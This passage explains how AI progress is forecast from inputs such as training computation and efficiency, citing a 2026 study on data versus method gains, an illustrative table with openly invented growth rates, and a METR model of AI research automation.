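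Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured separately how much better text and better models improved training efficiency. They took a published training method and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. At their largest scale, better text made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. A forecaster who accepts this result should watch the supply of good text closely. But the experiments used far less computation than commercial models and measured performance on fairly easy tests, so they may understate the benefit of methods that help mainly at large scale.

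Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of effective computation, which is actual computation multiplied by efficiency. The table uses invented growth rates to show what happens when growth in computation slows.

| Computation, growth per year | Efficiency, growth per year | Effective computation, growth per year | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 12× | 100% |
| 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 61% |
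| 1.5× | 2× | 3× | 44% |

Someone who extended a curve of scores against dates would expect the same speed in all three cases. An input-based forecast would be better in the second case if the forecaster saw the slowdown in computation coming. Forecasters often can, because developers have to order chips and build data centres well before they use them. The third case is harder because the forecaster must also know that efficiency depends on computation.

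The approach replaces some guesses with others. Forecasters usually estimate future efficiency by extending a past trend, and the relation between inputs and scores can change, as Zhang, Jin and colleagues found on hard mathematics. AI-assisted research makes projection harder, because capability then becomes an input to its own growth. Thomas Kwa's model in METR's *Notes* forecasts the automation of AI research with only eight parameters. In February 2026 it predicted 99% automation in about 2032, which is too far ahead to check yet.

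Outsiders also lack some of the data they need. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation instead of dates. Such a graph would show whether the 2026 models improved because OpenAI used much more computation or because it used computation better.
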